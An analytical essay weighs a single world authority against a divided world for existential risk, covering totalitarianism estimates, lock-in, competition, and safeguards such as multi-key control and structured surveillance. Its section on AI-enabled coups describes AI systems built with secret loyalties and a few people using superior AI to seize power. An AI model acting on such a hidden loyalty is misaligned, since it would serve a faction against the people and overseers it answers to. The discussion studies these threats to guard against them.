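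80,000 Hours estimates the risk of lasting totalitarianism by multiplying three probabilities. It gives a 25 per cent chance that technology, and AI in particular, makes such rule possible within about a century, a 25 per cent chance that someone then tries to establish it, and a 5 per cent chance that they succeed. The product is about 0.3 per cent, though the organisation is very unsure of each figure. If the same risk recurred every century, it would reach about 3 per cent in a thousand years, not far from Caplan's 5 per cent.

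The last of the three figures is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. If the world had already united, there would be no outside countries to do so. If that raised the chance of success from 5 to 50 per cent, the risk for the century would rise to about 3 per cent.

### Is the danger great enough?

These disadvantages might be acceptable if the alternative were the devastation of civilisation. In his 2018 blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which shares its title with Bostrom's paper, Hanson admires Bostrom but questions how he weighs the benefits of stronger government against its drawbacks. Bostrom looked for new benefits and said little about the drawbacks because people already knew them. Hanson thinks anyone who searches the distant future for new advantages should search just as hard for new disadvantages.

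He suggests one himself: a world government might choose collective suicide. If you live to 83, you live through about a thousand months, and if a single suicidal month were always fatal, you would have to get through all of them without one. A world government able to end humanity would likewise have to avoid ever becoming suicidal for as long as it existed. To have an even chance of surviving a thousand periods, it would need a risk of no more than 0.07 per cent in each.

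Whether this favours many governments depends on how much each can destroy. Suppose each government has a 1 per cent chance per century of making a fatal decision. If ten governments can each destroy only their own country, humanity is almost certain to survive the century. If each can destroy the whole world, the risk of global destruction is 9.6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent under a single government. Hanson's argument against a single government is therefore strong when weapons can destroy only one country, but Bostrom is worried about weapons that can destroy far more.

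Hanson also doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous, and says he has never seen data showing that they are. He quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg looked at an index of weapon lethality, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large teams. One reader replied that someone who steals a weapon doesn't pay the cost of developing it.

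This evidence counts against claims that the world is already becoming like "easy nukes". It bears less on Bostrom's hypothesis, because a single future invention could break the pattern without a prior trend. Hanson also worries more generally that "bad cases make bad law". Nobody can easily compare an unlikely disaster that stronger government might prevent with one it might cause, so focusing on extreme cases may lead to poor policy. He would rather improve governance in general, so that people could have more of its benefits without the drawbacks.

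*Existential security* (2023), by Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry, raises a political objection. It draws on the theory of "securitisation", which concerns how describing something as a threat to survival can justify emergency measures that people would otherwise reject. On this view, appeals to the survival of humanity could help powerful states extend their control over everyone else. Governments tend to keep emergency powers. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and it repeatedly renewed several of the law's temporary surveillance powers until 2020. The threats may still be real, but the objection is a reason to distrust anyone who cites them to ask for permanent powers.

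### Did rivalry make Europe rich?

A singleton might also slow progress, even if it never became a tyranny. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe became modern because no empire ruled most of it again after Rome fell. Rulers competed for trade, talent and military advantage, and people with unpopular ideas could look for another patron. Columbus failed to persuade the king of Portugal to pay for his voyage, but eventually succeeded in Spain. In China, the imperial court ended Admiral Zheng He's ocean voyages in the 1430s, and no rival Chinese ruler could continue them.

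Other historians put less weight on competition. Kenneth Pomeranz argues in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century, and that England then pulled ahead because it had accessible coal and could draw on the resources of the Americas. Eighteenth-century India had many competing states but no industrial revolution. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of political division from everything else that made Europe different.

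Wars between Europe's competing states also killed a great many people, several million of them in the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 alone. Much of the progress was in weapons. The economic historian Philip Hoffman attributes Europe's conquests to the constant wars in which its rulers improved their guns and ships. Jebari and Adler cite both him and Scheidel on the danger of such rivalry. If Scheidel is right, a world of competing states would discover more technologies than a united one, including both beneficial ones and the civilisation-destroying ones that Bostrom calls black balls.

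### Taking power with few helpers

Even tyrants have usually needed the cooperation of many people. The leaders of the August 1991 coup against Gorbachev held the nuclear briefcases, but elite troops under their command refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed after three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a head of state could use machines loyal only to him in place of people who might refuse an order. Someone who helped build the systems could give them a secret loyalty that would remain after the army or government started using them. Or a few people at a leading AI company or project could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's, and use them to plan a coup, develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

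Suppose a coup needs 100 people, each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The coup has a 0.6 per cent chance of success. If AI reduces the number of people needed to five, the chance rises to 77 per cent. Real refusals are not independent, since people watch what others do, but the example shows how much safety can depend on the number of people who have to agree.

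Each of those 100 people has something like a veto. Coordination between states aims to require more people's consent for a dangerous step, but AI could reduce the number whose consent is needed. In a divided world, a successful coup captures one state, and other states can still oppose it. Under a singleton, perhaps a handful of people could capture the only government.

AI might also allow a small group to create a singleton without anyone else's agreement. A government with a large enough lead might defeat its rivals or threaten them into submission. Such a singleton would solve Bostrom's coordination problems, but most of humanity would have had no say in how they were solved.

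### Collapse without an enemy

A world without rivals or terrorists could still collapse by accident. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim suggests that if technological development continues indefinitely, society's systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. He adds this to Bostrom's list as another type of vulnerability, in which harmless inventions build up until they are dangerous together.

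His basic model applies the formula for the risk from independent actors to the parts of a system. If a system needs all of its 100 parts, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing, the system has a 9.5 per cent chance of failing. A farm once needed little more than a family, a blacksmith and draught animals, and it could often borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may also need satellites, computer chips and remote servers that thousands of other farms rely on too.

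Such dependence can be hard to see. Carmakers used several suppliers of metallic paint to protect themselves, but after the Japanese tsunami of 2011 they discovered that all the suppliers bought a pigment from the same factory, which had shut down. Companies also invest too little in preventing such failures, because a company can lose no more than its own business and so has no reason to pay for protecting everyone else. Moderate precautions may make things worse, because they prevent the small failures that would reveal the weakness while the system continues to grow.

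Manheim says that any of the hypothesis's several assumptions could turn out to be false. New technologies may make systems both more efficient and more robust, as some computer networks already are. Society may become rich enough to afford plenty of spare capacity, or engineers may learn to find weaknesses before anything fails. A worldwide collapse also requires that people can no longer go back to simpler methods, and that failures spread between systems or strike many at once. Supply chains have often failed in these ways on a small scale, but never came near Bostrom's threshold.

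Better policing and changes in people's motives would not reduce this danger, but Manheim thinks restrictions on technology and effective global governance plausibly could. A world government could require companies to keep reserves and could pay for backup systems, but it might also put the whole world on one payment system or one type of seed. Ecosystems are resilient partly because different species can do the same job. Similarly, if two independent suppliers each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, and either can meet the need alone, the chance of losing both is 0.01 per cent. Fewer independent actors are therefore safer when one failure is enough for disaster, but more are safer when a disaster requires all of them to fail.

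### Could a singleton protect itself from failure?

Bostrom responds to the concern about lost competition by arguing that a singleton need not be uniform. It could contain many different people and groups with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, and it could deliberately preserve different societies in different regions. People could then move between regions and copy what worked, while the central authority dealt only with matters such as dangerous weapons. It also need not have the rigidity of a large human bureaucracy or its tendency to expand.

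Federal states already work somewhat like this, but the arrangement lasts only as long as the centre respects it. Germany was a federation when Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and a year later a new law abolished the state parliaments. Other countries eventually defeated him. A world federation would have no outside countries to do that, so its regions would need some power of their own that the centre could not take away.

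Daniel Deudney, a scholar of international politics, would therefore avoid a world state. According to Jebari and Adler, he proposes requiring several separate authorities to agree before anyone could use nuclear weapons or other means of mass destruction. This resembles the two keys of the Thor missiles, but it would apply to every arsenal. Jebari and Adler count it as a world system of governance. If the authorities were truly separate, though, the world might have several bodies with vetoes instead of a single ruler, and vetoes can also block a response to an emergency.

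Tyrannies can also end without outside help. *Singleton* notes that the Soviet Union became less brutal after Stalin's death and China after Mao's, and expresses doubt that dictatorships are very stable. Isolated societies would be a better test, and *Singleton* suggests Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. That regime lasted more than 250 years and fell just 15 years after American warships arrived in 1853 to demand that the country open its ports. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of the population in four years, and stopped only when Vietnam invaded. Internal change could end a world tyranny, but the record gives little reason to count on it.

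The present world is not free of tyranny either, since about half of all countries are autocracies, according to 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*. *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, says that people notice the harm governments do more than the harm that comes from having none. It claims that the worst excesses of Stalin's regime affected the average person less than the absence of government in Somalia. That claim is debatable, and it concerns anarchy within a country. Most people today live under a working government, even though states have no authority above them.

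A stronger reply is that a divided world may not stay divided. If one state or company gained a decisive lead in some technology, it could impose a singleton, perhaps a tyrannical one. Bostrom points out that a singleton people had created beforehand might share power and wealth more fairly. Caplan's 0.1 per cent does not cover this possibility, because it applies only if the number of countries does not fall, and conquest would reduce that number. A peaceful union should be compared with a world that declines to unite and might later be conquered. If such a world had a 10 per cent chance of conquest, and half of all conquerors established a lasting tyranny, the risk of lasting tyranny would be about 5 per cent, close to the 6 per cent for a peaceful union in the earlier example.

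## Lock-in and the comparison of risks over time

No tyranny has lasted the thousand years that Caplan had in mind, but a future one might if the things that ended earlier regimes no longer worked against it. This would be a case of lock-in, where some feature of the world, such as who rules or by what values, becomes very hard to change for a very long time. Comparing a single authority with a divided world means weighing the chance of lock-in under the first against a risk of catastrophe that recurs every year under the second, so the result depends on how many years one counts.

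### What has ended regimes so far

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman discuss four causes in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report for the research organisation Forethought. Foreign rivals are the most obvious. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered it. Rivals can also weaken a regime by example. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in freer countries were plainly richer and happier.

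Rulers also die, and their successors may want something different. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Medicine might eventually end ageing, and AI systems need not die. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. Most dictators presumably lose power in other ways first, so longer lives would matter most to rulers who had already removed every other threat to their power.

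People sometimes overthrow their own governments. If loyal machines replaced soldiers and police, as in the AI-enabled coups described earlier, nobody inside the government would side with the rebels. Without such help, they would have little chance against a far stronger government.

New technologies can also change what people value. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop if society reached "technological maturity", the point at which it had invented every major technology. A ruling power with a large enough lead might be secure before then, because no single invention would help its opponents enough to overthrow it.

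A world authority would have no foreign rivals from the start, unless it one day met an alien civilisation. To remove the other three causes, it would need technology that does not exist yet.

### How AI could preserve a government's aims

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could provide that technology. They think that if AI could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, people could build an institution that pursued almost any chosen aim for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

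The institution would have to preserve its aims exactly. With a written constitution, later generations have to guess what its drafters would have thought about new problems. An AI that had learned the drafters' views in detail could answer such questions, and the institution could keep copies of it in many places. Suppose each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in a year. If the institution keeps three copies, follows the majority and repairs any damage every year, the chance that most of them are corrupted at once is about 0.03 per cent a year. With five copies, it is about 0.001 per cent.

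The AI systems would also have to pursue the institution's goals. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this for very capable AI, but Finnveden and his co-authors think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough. The institution could also use slow and expensive safety methods, because it could ban any AI that might compete with its own.

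These systems might still change as they learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could regularly reset them to an earlier state. For hard cases, it could start several fresh copies of the original AI, present the evidence to each in a different order and compare their answers. If some subject kept unsettling them, the institution could ban all study of that subject. An extremely cautious institution could halt all progress in philosophy and technology.

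The institution would then have to survive disasters and enemies. An asteroid impact or volcanic eruption can block out the sun for years, but AI systems could run on nuclear power and would not need crops. To stop rebels, the institution could assign an AI to watch each person. Finnveden and his co-authors estimate that renting computing power similar to or greater than that of a human brain cost about 10 dollars an hour in 2022. Watching one person around the clock would therefore have cost almost 90,000 dollars a year, and watching everyone several times world GDP. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At those rates, the cost would reach the 140 dollars per person of Bostrom's Panopticon after about 11 to 36 years. Less surveillance might be enough, since the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction,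 creating a rival power or escaping into space.

Finnveden and his co-authors are fairly sure about storage and defence, but less sure that the AI systems' values would never drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They claim only that this is possible, and accept that perhaps almost nobody would want an institution whose goals they could not later change.

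The safeguards also have limits. A majority vote protects against random errors, but copies of the same AI may all react to a new argument in the same way, much as governments that rely on the same report tend to make the same mistakes. The institution could shield the copies from such arguments only if it recognised the danger in time. Hacking is another uncertainty, because one attack on a highly centralised system could cause problems everywhere.

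Hanson suspects that a world government might also "rot". Guive Assadi explains in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that legal systems, software and companies all seem to decay with age, and a world government would have no competition to keep it effective. Resetting its AI systems could undo some of the decay, but the restored systems may no longer suit a world that has changed. The government could avoid this mismatch by preventing change. Caplan even thinks stagnation could make a global tyranny more secure, because "Avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than one that requires rulers to work out which changes threaten them.

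Holden Karnofsky relied on lock-in when he argued that this could be the most important century in history. In a later Cold Takes post, *Weak point in “most important century”*, he named lock-in as one of the weakest points of his case and called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail, though nobody can test what an institution would do over a million years.

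### From ten years in power to permanent rule

A government may not need all this technology at first. William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that rulers who could secure their power for 10 years might use that time to secure it for another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

How well this works depends on how quickly the rulers become more secure. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first stage, which lasts ten years, and each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before but carries half the chance of losing power. They then have about an 81 per cent chance of ruling forever. If the chance instead stays at 10 per cent per stage, they will eventually lose power, but they have about a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten stages, or over 10,000 years.

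MacAskill answers the objection that the effects of present actions will "wash out" over time, as most effects have so far. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops. The comparison is a good reminder that past turbulence does not prove that turbulence will continue forever. But it gives no reason to think that history will settle down, so his case depends on the mechanisms he describes.

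Several of them concern control over people's values. A ruler who could design the next generation would not have to spy on it, because its members would never want to rebel. People might also alter their own minds, for example to make their religious faith unshakeable. If they lived forever and kept their power, their beliefs could shape the future indefinitely. MacAskill adds that dictators are more likely than most people to be sadistic or psychopathic, and would face little pressure to listen to opposing moral arguments.

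Lock-in can also happen when power is divided among several actors. Countries could build AI systems that permanently enforce a treaty between them. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the groups that reach them first might keep them forever, and latecomers could never change how power is divided.

MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgement based on the view that AGI will probably arrive this century and cause explosive technological progress. Anyone who expects slower change should expect less to be settled this century.

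### When competition decides

Assadi worries about the opposite danger, that nobody will control the future. In an "evolutionary future", competition pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

This may have happened when people took up farming. Farmers could get more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so their communities grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers were driven away, died or were forced to become farmers. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably have preferred the old way of life, but nobody could make that choice for the whole world.

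Competition might change future people just as deeply. If digital minds did most of the world's work, those that worked hardest might make the most copies of themselves. Bostrom has suggested that they could even stop being conscious if consciousness did not help them compete.

People now seem to have much more freedom to choose. Many countries restrict nuclear power, for example, although Assadi thinks this puts them at an economic disadvantage. But he argues that this freedom may not last. If resources are limited, growth in wealth per person must eventually stop, and a rising population could then push people back towards subsistence. Technology also changes so quickly that competition has little time to eliminate inefficient customs. If progress slowed, competition would have much longer to eliminate them.

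Assadi's model asks three questions in order:

1. Will there be a world government? It could ban practices that give an advantage but that people do not want.
2. If not, will there be strong multilateral coordination? States could achieve the same by agreement.
3. If there is neither, will defence have a strong advantage over attack? Communities could then ignore their competitors. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands, for instance, kept their way of life partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

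If the answer to all three questions is no, Assadi finds it hard to see what could prevent an evolutionary future. A yes to any of them makes choice possible but doesn't guarantee it, since a world government might do nothing. The probability of an evolutionary future is therefore at least the probability that all three answers are no, which is the product of the probabilities of each no, given the earlier noes. If, for illustration, those probabilities were 70, 60 and 50 per cent, the result would be 21 per cent. These probabilities are conditional on neither extinction nor an AI takeover happening first.

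Assadi concludes that people would need very confident beliefs about the future to dismiss the possibility. This seems too strong. Someone who thinks each condition has an 80 per cent chance of appearing if the earlier ones fail would get a minimum probability of only 0.8 per cent. But even that much confidence in the second condition is hard to justify. Countries might build machines to enforce their treaties, for example, but each would have to trust the other's engineers. The winning code in a 2015 programming contest seemed to verify nuclear warheads correctly but would accept objects with hardly any fissile material.

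Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models an extreme case. Colonists travel between stars in "seeds", and each seed that arrives grows into a colony that launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that colonists have varied values, that nobody owns a star before reaching it and that the process has gone on for a very long time. Under these assumptions, the colonists at the frontier are those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, because everyone slower has fallen behind.

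Let *R* be the resources a colony has available when it launches its seeds, *C* the cost of each seed and *A* the number that must set out for one to survive the journey. While there are still plenty of empty stars, each colony founds

*G* = *R* / (*CA*)

new colonies on average. If *G* were above 1, some colonists could launch earlier, with fewer resources, and pull ahead without dying out. Their descendants would become the new frontier. This continues until *G* equals 1, so a colony that launches a thousand seeds will on average found only one new colony. The frontier spends all its growth on speed, even if none of the original colonists wanted that.

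The model depends on a lack of coordination. Hanson (2008) writes that the outcome will depend on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate during a crucial era. The model also depends on how much selection takes place. *Space races* points out that if each journey covers a very long distance, there are few generations of colonists, so competition has fewer chances to change them. If colonies could store their values without error, as Finnveden and his co-authors expect, there might be little variation for competition to act on.

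Shulman asked on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), how much faster a civilisation of "Locusts", who care only about expanding, would spread than one that wants to fill its stars with happy people. The second civilisation could expand first and create happy people once its territory was safe. Its better values would then put it at little disadvantage, provided that it kept them in the meantime and its territory was easy to defend.

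### A worked comparison

Suppose a world of many independent actors has a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, close to the 0.18 per cent implied by Ord's estimate of one in six for this century. Suppose also that a single authority would lower the yearly risk to 0.05 per cent, but would have a one-off 20 per cent chance of turning permanently bad at its creation. These figures are illustrative, and the comparison counts a catastrophe and a permanently bad authority as equally bad.

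By the earlier yearly-risk formula, the divided world has a 0.998ᵗ chance of avoiding catastrophe for *t* years. The single authority has a 0.8 × 0.9995ᵗ chance of avoiding both bad outcomes.

| Years | Chance of a bad outcome with many actors | Chance of a bad outcome with a single authority |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 22% |
| 100 | 18% | 24% |
| 149 | 26% | 26% |
| 200 | 33% | 28% |
| 500 | 63% | 38% |

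The single authority becomes the less risky option only after about 149 years. This period would be about 34 years if the authority had a 5 per cent chance of turning bad, and about 460 years if the chance were 50 per cent.

If both yearly risks halve every 50 years, perhaps because people develop better defences, the divided world has about a 13 per cent chance of ever suffering a catastrophe, while the single authority has about a 23 per cent chance of one bad outcome or the other. The authority never becomes the safer option. It would eventually do so only if the risks took more than about 103 years to halve.

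The comparison so far includes a chance of lock-in only for the single authority. If the divided world also had a 10 per cent chance of an evolutionary future as bad as tyranny, and the authority would prevent that future, the authority would become the better option after about 78 years. At 20 per cent, it would be the better option from the start. But Assadi does not claim that an evolutionary future would be bad, and futurists disagree about whether it would be.

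The comparison also depends on treating the two outcomes as equally bad. The authority would be the better option after about 68 years if a permanently bad authority were half as bad as a catastrophe, but only after about 390 years if the catastrophe were half as bad as a permanently bad authority. An event that just met Bostrom's threshold could be much less bad than permanent tyranny, because it would leave up to 85 per cent of people alive and might allow civilisation to recover.

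MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. He also thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if no one from Earth did. On that view, extinction may be less bad in the very long run than it first appears, though it would be no less terrible for the people who died.

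### Will the dangerous period end?

The astronomer Carl Sagan used the phrase "time of perils" for a period in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argues that humanity entered such a period with the first atomic test in 1945. He expects it to last a few centuries at most, because humanity will either reduce the risk or fail to survive it. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity would have only a 16 per cent chance of surviving for a thousand years.

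A period of "a few centuries at most" could end before or after the 149-year mark. If the yearly risks in the example stayed constant for 100 years and then fell to zero, the chance of a bad outcome would be 18 per cent in the divided world and 24 per cent under the single authority. If they fell to zero after 300 years, the chances would be 45 per cent and 31 per cent. People who agree with Ord that the danger is temporary can therefore still disagree about whether to unite.

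Thorstad doubts that there is good reason to expect risk to fall rapidly. He is responding to people who think that the present risk is high and that reducing it would be enormously valuable. In a simple version of his model, each future century is worth *v* and has the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Removing all the risk from this century, but none from later ones, adds only *v*, the value of a single century, because humanity faces the same risk again in the next century. Reducing the risk now has astronomical value only if later centuries are much safer.

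If Thorstad is right that a high risk would probably persist, this favours an authority that could lower it in every century. But he also doubts that the risk is so high, which favours waiting. If both yearly risks in the example were a tenth as large, the single authority would need almost 1,500 years to break even. He also doubts that uniting the world would reduce the risk by much, and a smaller reduction would delay the break-even point further.

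The dangerous period might end if societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, or if people become better at governing powerful technologies. Neither is certain, and wealth also pays for research that creates new dangers.

Settling other planets would protect against a disaster on Earth, but it might create new enemies. Émile Torres argues in Nautilus, using ideas from evolutionary biology and international relations, that settling the universe could make humanity's annihilation more likely. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this picture of conflict "largely flawed" and warns that taking it too seriously could prevent people from flourishing in space. The answer depends partly on whether one settlement could destroy another. If defence is much easier than attack, separate settlements are useful backups. Otherwise, each new settlement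 may be another independent actor that can cause a catastrophe and is too far away for any authority to police.

### The value of keeping options open

A divided world can unite later, but if it unites now under an authority that becomes locked in, people may never be able to undo that decision. This gives them a reason to wait while they learn more about the danger.

In the example, suppose people think the yearly risks are equally likely to stay constant or to halve every 50 years. Uniting immediately gives them about a 70 per cent chance of avoiding every bad outcome for 500 years, and never uniting gives them 62 per cent. If they wait 50 years to find out whether the risks are falling, and unite only if the risks have stayed constant, they have a 72 per cent chance. But if they need a century to find out, waiting is hardly better than uniting immediately.

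Waiting also assumes that the choice will still be available later, but a catastrophe or a conqueror could remove it. Finnveden and his co-authors count it as lock-in if many independent groups set off into space in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently impossible. The case for uniting before such a dispersal is stronger than the case for uniting at any particular time while everyone is still on Earth.

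People could also try to create an authority that leaves most questions open. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might resist every source of change except a few people have approved, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Ord similarly hopes that humanity will first make itself safe and then take a long time to reflect on what kind of future it wants. This may require some stability, because otherwise any group could seize power and end the discussion.

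Keeping the authority within those limits is difficult. People might give it emergency powers for only ten years, but MacAskill's argument about escape velocity suggests that its leaders could use those years to obtain 20 more. An expiry date protects the option of ending the authority only if someone outside its control can enforce it when it arrives.

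## Ways to lower the risk without concentrating power

People could limit a coordinating authority in several ways, such as by giving it an expiry date. These limits could greatly strengthen the case for a single authority by making it less likely to turn permanently bad. A different approach keeps the same number of independent actors and reduces the harm each can do.

### Mandates, courts, expiry dates and exit

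Bostrom's argument supports a much narrower authority than a general world government. Within states, it supports the power to stop acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. Between states, it supports the power to prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulate possible black balls and manage the worst problems with shared resources. The authority would not have to make states cooperate on anything else.

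A narrow mandate would stop officials from using powers meant for pandemics against protesters or tax evaders. It would also delay the response to a new danger, because people must first agree that the mandate covers it. A vague mandate is quicker to use but easier to extend beyond its original purpose. For example, the UN Security Council can act against any "threat to the peace", a term the UN Charter does not define, and in 2014 the Council decided that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was one.

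A court can decide whether the authority has exceeded its mandate, which protects people from unlawful searches and arrests. But secrecy makes this difficult. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which normally hears only from the government, rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012. The court later reported that its scrutiny led to substantial changes in about a quarter of applications during three months of 2013. But judges depend on what officials tell them. In 2019 an inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor one former campaign adviser. Delay is easier to manage than secrecy, because in an emergency the US attorney general can authorise surveillance at once and apply to the court within seven days.

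Expiry dates stop emergency powers from outlasting the emergency. In South Africa, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless parliament extends it. The first extension needs a simple majority, but later ones need 60 per cent of the vote and last three months at most. But this means a minority can end the powers while the danger remains. Arms treaties can also run out too soon. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension and ended in February 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was first set to last 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. That made the treaty more secure, but states without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to demand faster disarmament in return for renewing it.

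A right to leave protects members from an authority that turns against them. But the state that wants to leave may be the one that plans to break the rules, as with North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some governments have proposed that states leaving the treaty should return the nuclear materials and equipment they obtained as members. If the danger is too great to let any state stay outside, people could still have the right to move between member states.

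### Several keys

If several independent parties must agree before an authority can use a dangerous power, none of them can abuse it alone. Suppose there are three, and each has a 5 per cent chance of approving an abusive request and a 90 per cent chance of approving a necessary one. If all three must agree, one abusive request in 8,000 succeeds, but 27 per cent of necessary requests fail. If any two are enough, about one abusive request in 140 succeeds, and 3 per cent of necessary requests fail.

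The parties must be hard to capture together. The Soviet Union had three nuclear briefcases, one each for the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. Dividing them this way gave little protection during the August 1991 coup, because the defence minister was one of its leaders and the president was their prisoner.

Governments have divided authority over the smallpox virus for more than forty years. The last natural case was in 1977, but the following year a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that had apparently escaped from a laboratory. Laboratories around the world then destroyed their stocks or gave them up. Since 1984 only two have officially kept the virus, one in the United States and one in what is now Russia. The World Health Organization (WHO) inspects both, and an international committee it set up in 1999 must approve research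 with the live virus. The WHO's member states decide together whether to destroy the stocks.

The record is mixed. Nobody is known to have caught smallpox since 1978. But while the Soviet Union was one of the two trusted holders, it secretly produced the virus as a weapon. In 2014, American government scientists found forgotten vials of the virus in a storage room near Washington. The member states planned to destroy the stocks by 1999, but they have repeatedly put this off because they disagree about whether research still needs them. Each country can also physically open its own freezer without asking anyone. And controlling the two freezers may not be enough, because in 2018 Canadian researchers reported building horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they had ordered from a company.

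In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposes a way to help enforce shared control of AI through hardware. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI became dangerous. Manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware with a chip that lets it keep running only if three major international bodies all sign an approval each week. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. Each signature would apply to every device, so nobody could keep their own machines running while stopping everyone else's.

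With this design, any one body can stop the machines by refusing to sign, so disagreement leads to a pause. However, a single body could also threaten to shut down much of the world's AI to extract concessions. The chips might also fail to stop militaries. Buterin thinks a military is the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and says that governments exempt their own militaries from safety rules by default.

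### Surveillance that no one party can use alone

Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement, which he calls "structured transparency", for surveillance. Several independent parties would have to give permission for the system to operate. Officials would see only the information needed for a legitimate purpose, with names and other details removed where possible.

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, illustrate how this could work with a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing what else is in it. People often have to reveal a lot of information to prove one fact, as when a guard opens the bag and sees everything. The paper calls this the "bundling problem". It also describes a "copy problem", because anyone who receives information can usually reuse it, and a "recursive oversight problem", because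 whoever supervises the system needs access that they could abuse.

Cryptography can help with bundling and oversight. For example, three parties can share a key that no two of them can work out together. Suppose the key is 42. Two parties receive the random numbers 17 and 88, and the third receives 37, chosen so that the three numbers add up to 142, whose last two digits are the key. Any two parties who combine their numbers learn nothing about the key, because every possible key remains equally likely. Related methods let computers search encrypted data without decrypting it, and let auditors check that the computers ran only the agreed search.

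These tools have limits. Trask and colleagues say that the copy problem can never be fully solved, and an official who sees a recording could photograph the screen. Some methods also need heavy computation even for simple tasks, which would seriously hinder analysing continuous video from billions of people. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests using AI systems as monitors and wiping their memories afterwards. This would reduce what any human sees, but someone would still have to check that the operators had wiped the memories.

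Bostrom also imagines sharing the decision with the public. When software flagged suspicious activity, a hundred randomly chosen citizens would watch an anonymised recording, and the authorities would receive the original only if at least ten thought it needed investigation. If each citizen had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting an innocent person, about 3 per cent of innocent recordings would reach the authorities. If that chance were 10 per cent, about 55 per cent would. With the 820,000 false alarms a day from the earlier example, everyone on Earth would have to watch a recording about once every hundred days.

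Nielsen asks whether people could go further and design "provably beneficial surveillance" that would suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are today. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, some of them mathematical, rather than a mathematical proof that the whole system is safe. He is surprised that companies such as Apple have done relatively little harm, given that they know more about many people than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens. He also notes that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition, so there may be many untried ways to improve them. But Apple cannot arrest anyone, as Nielsen partly acknowledges, so its record is weak evidence of what a government would do with the same information.

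### Would a system built for emergencies stay switched off?

Bostrom warns that building the High-tech Panopticon in advance and leaving it mostly switched off would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the police can activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and a later government could use them out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in its own judgement.

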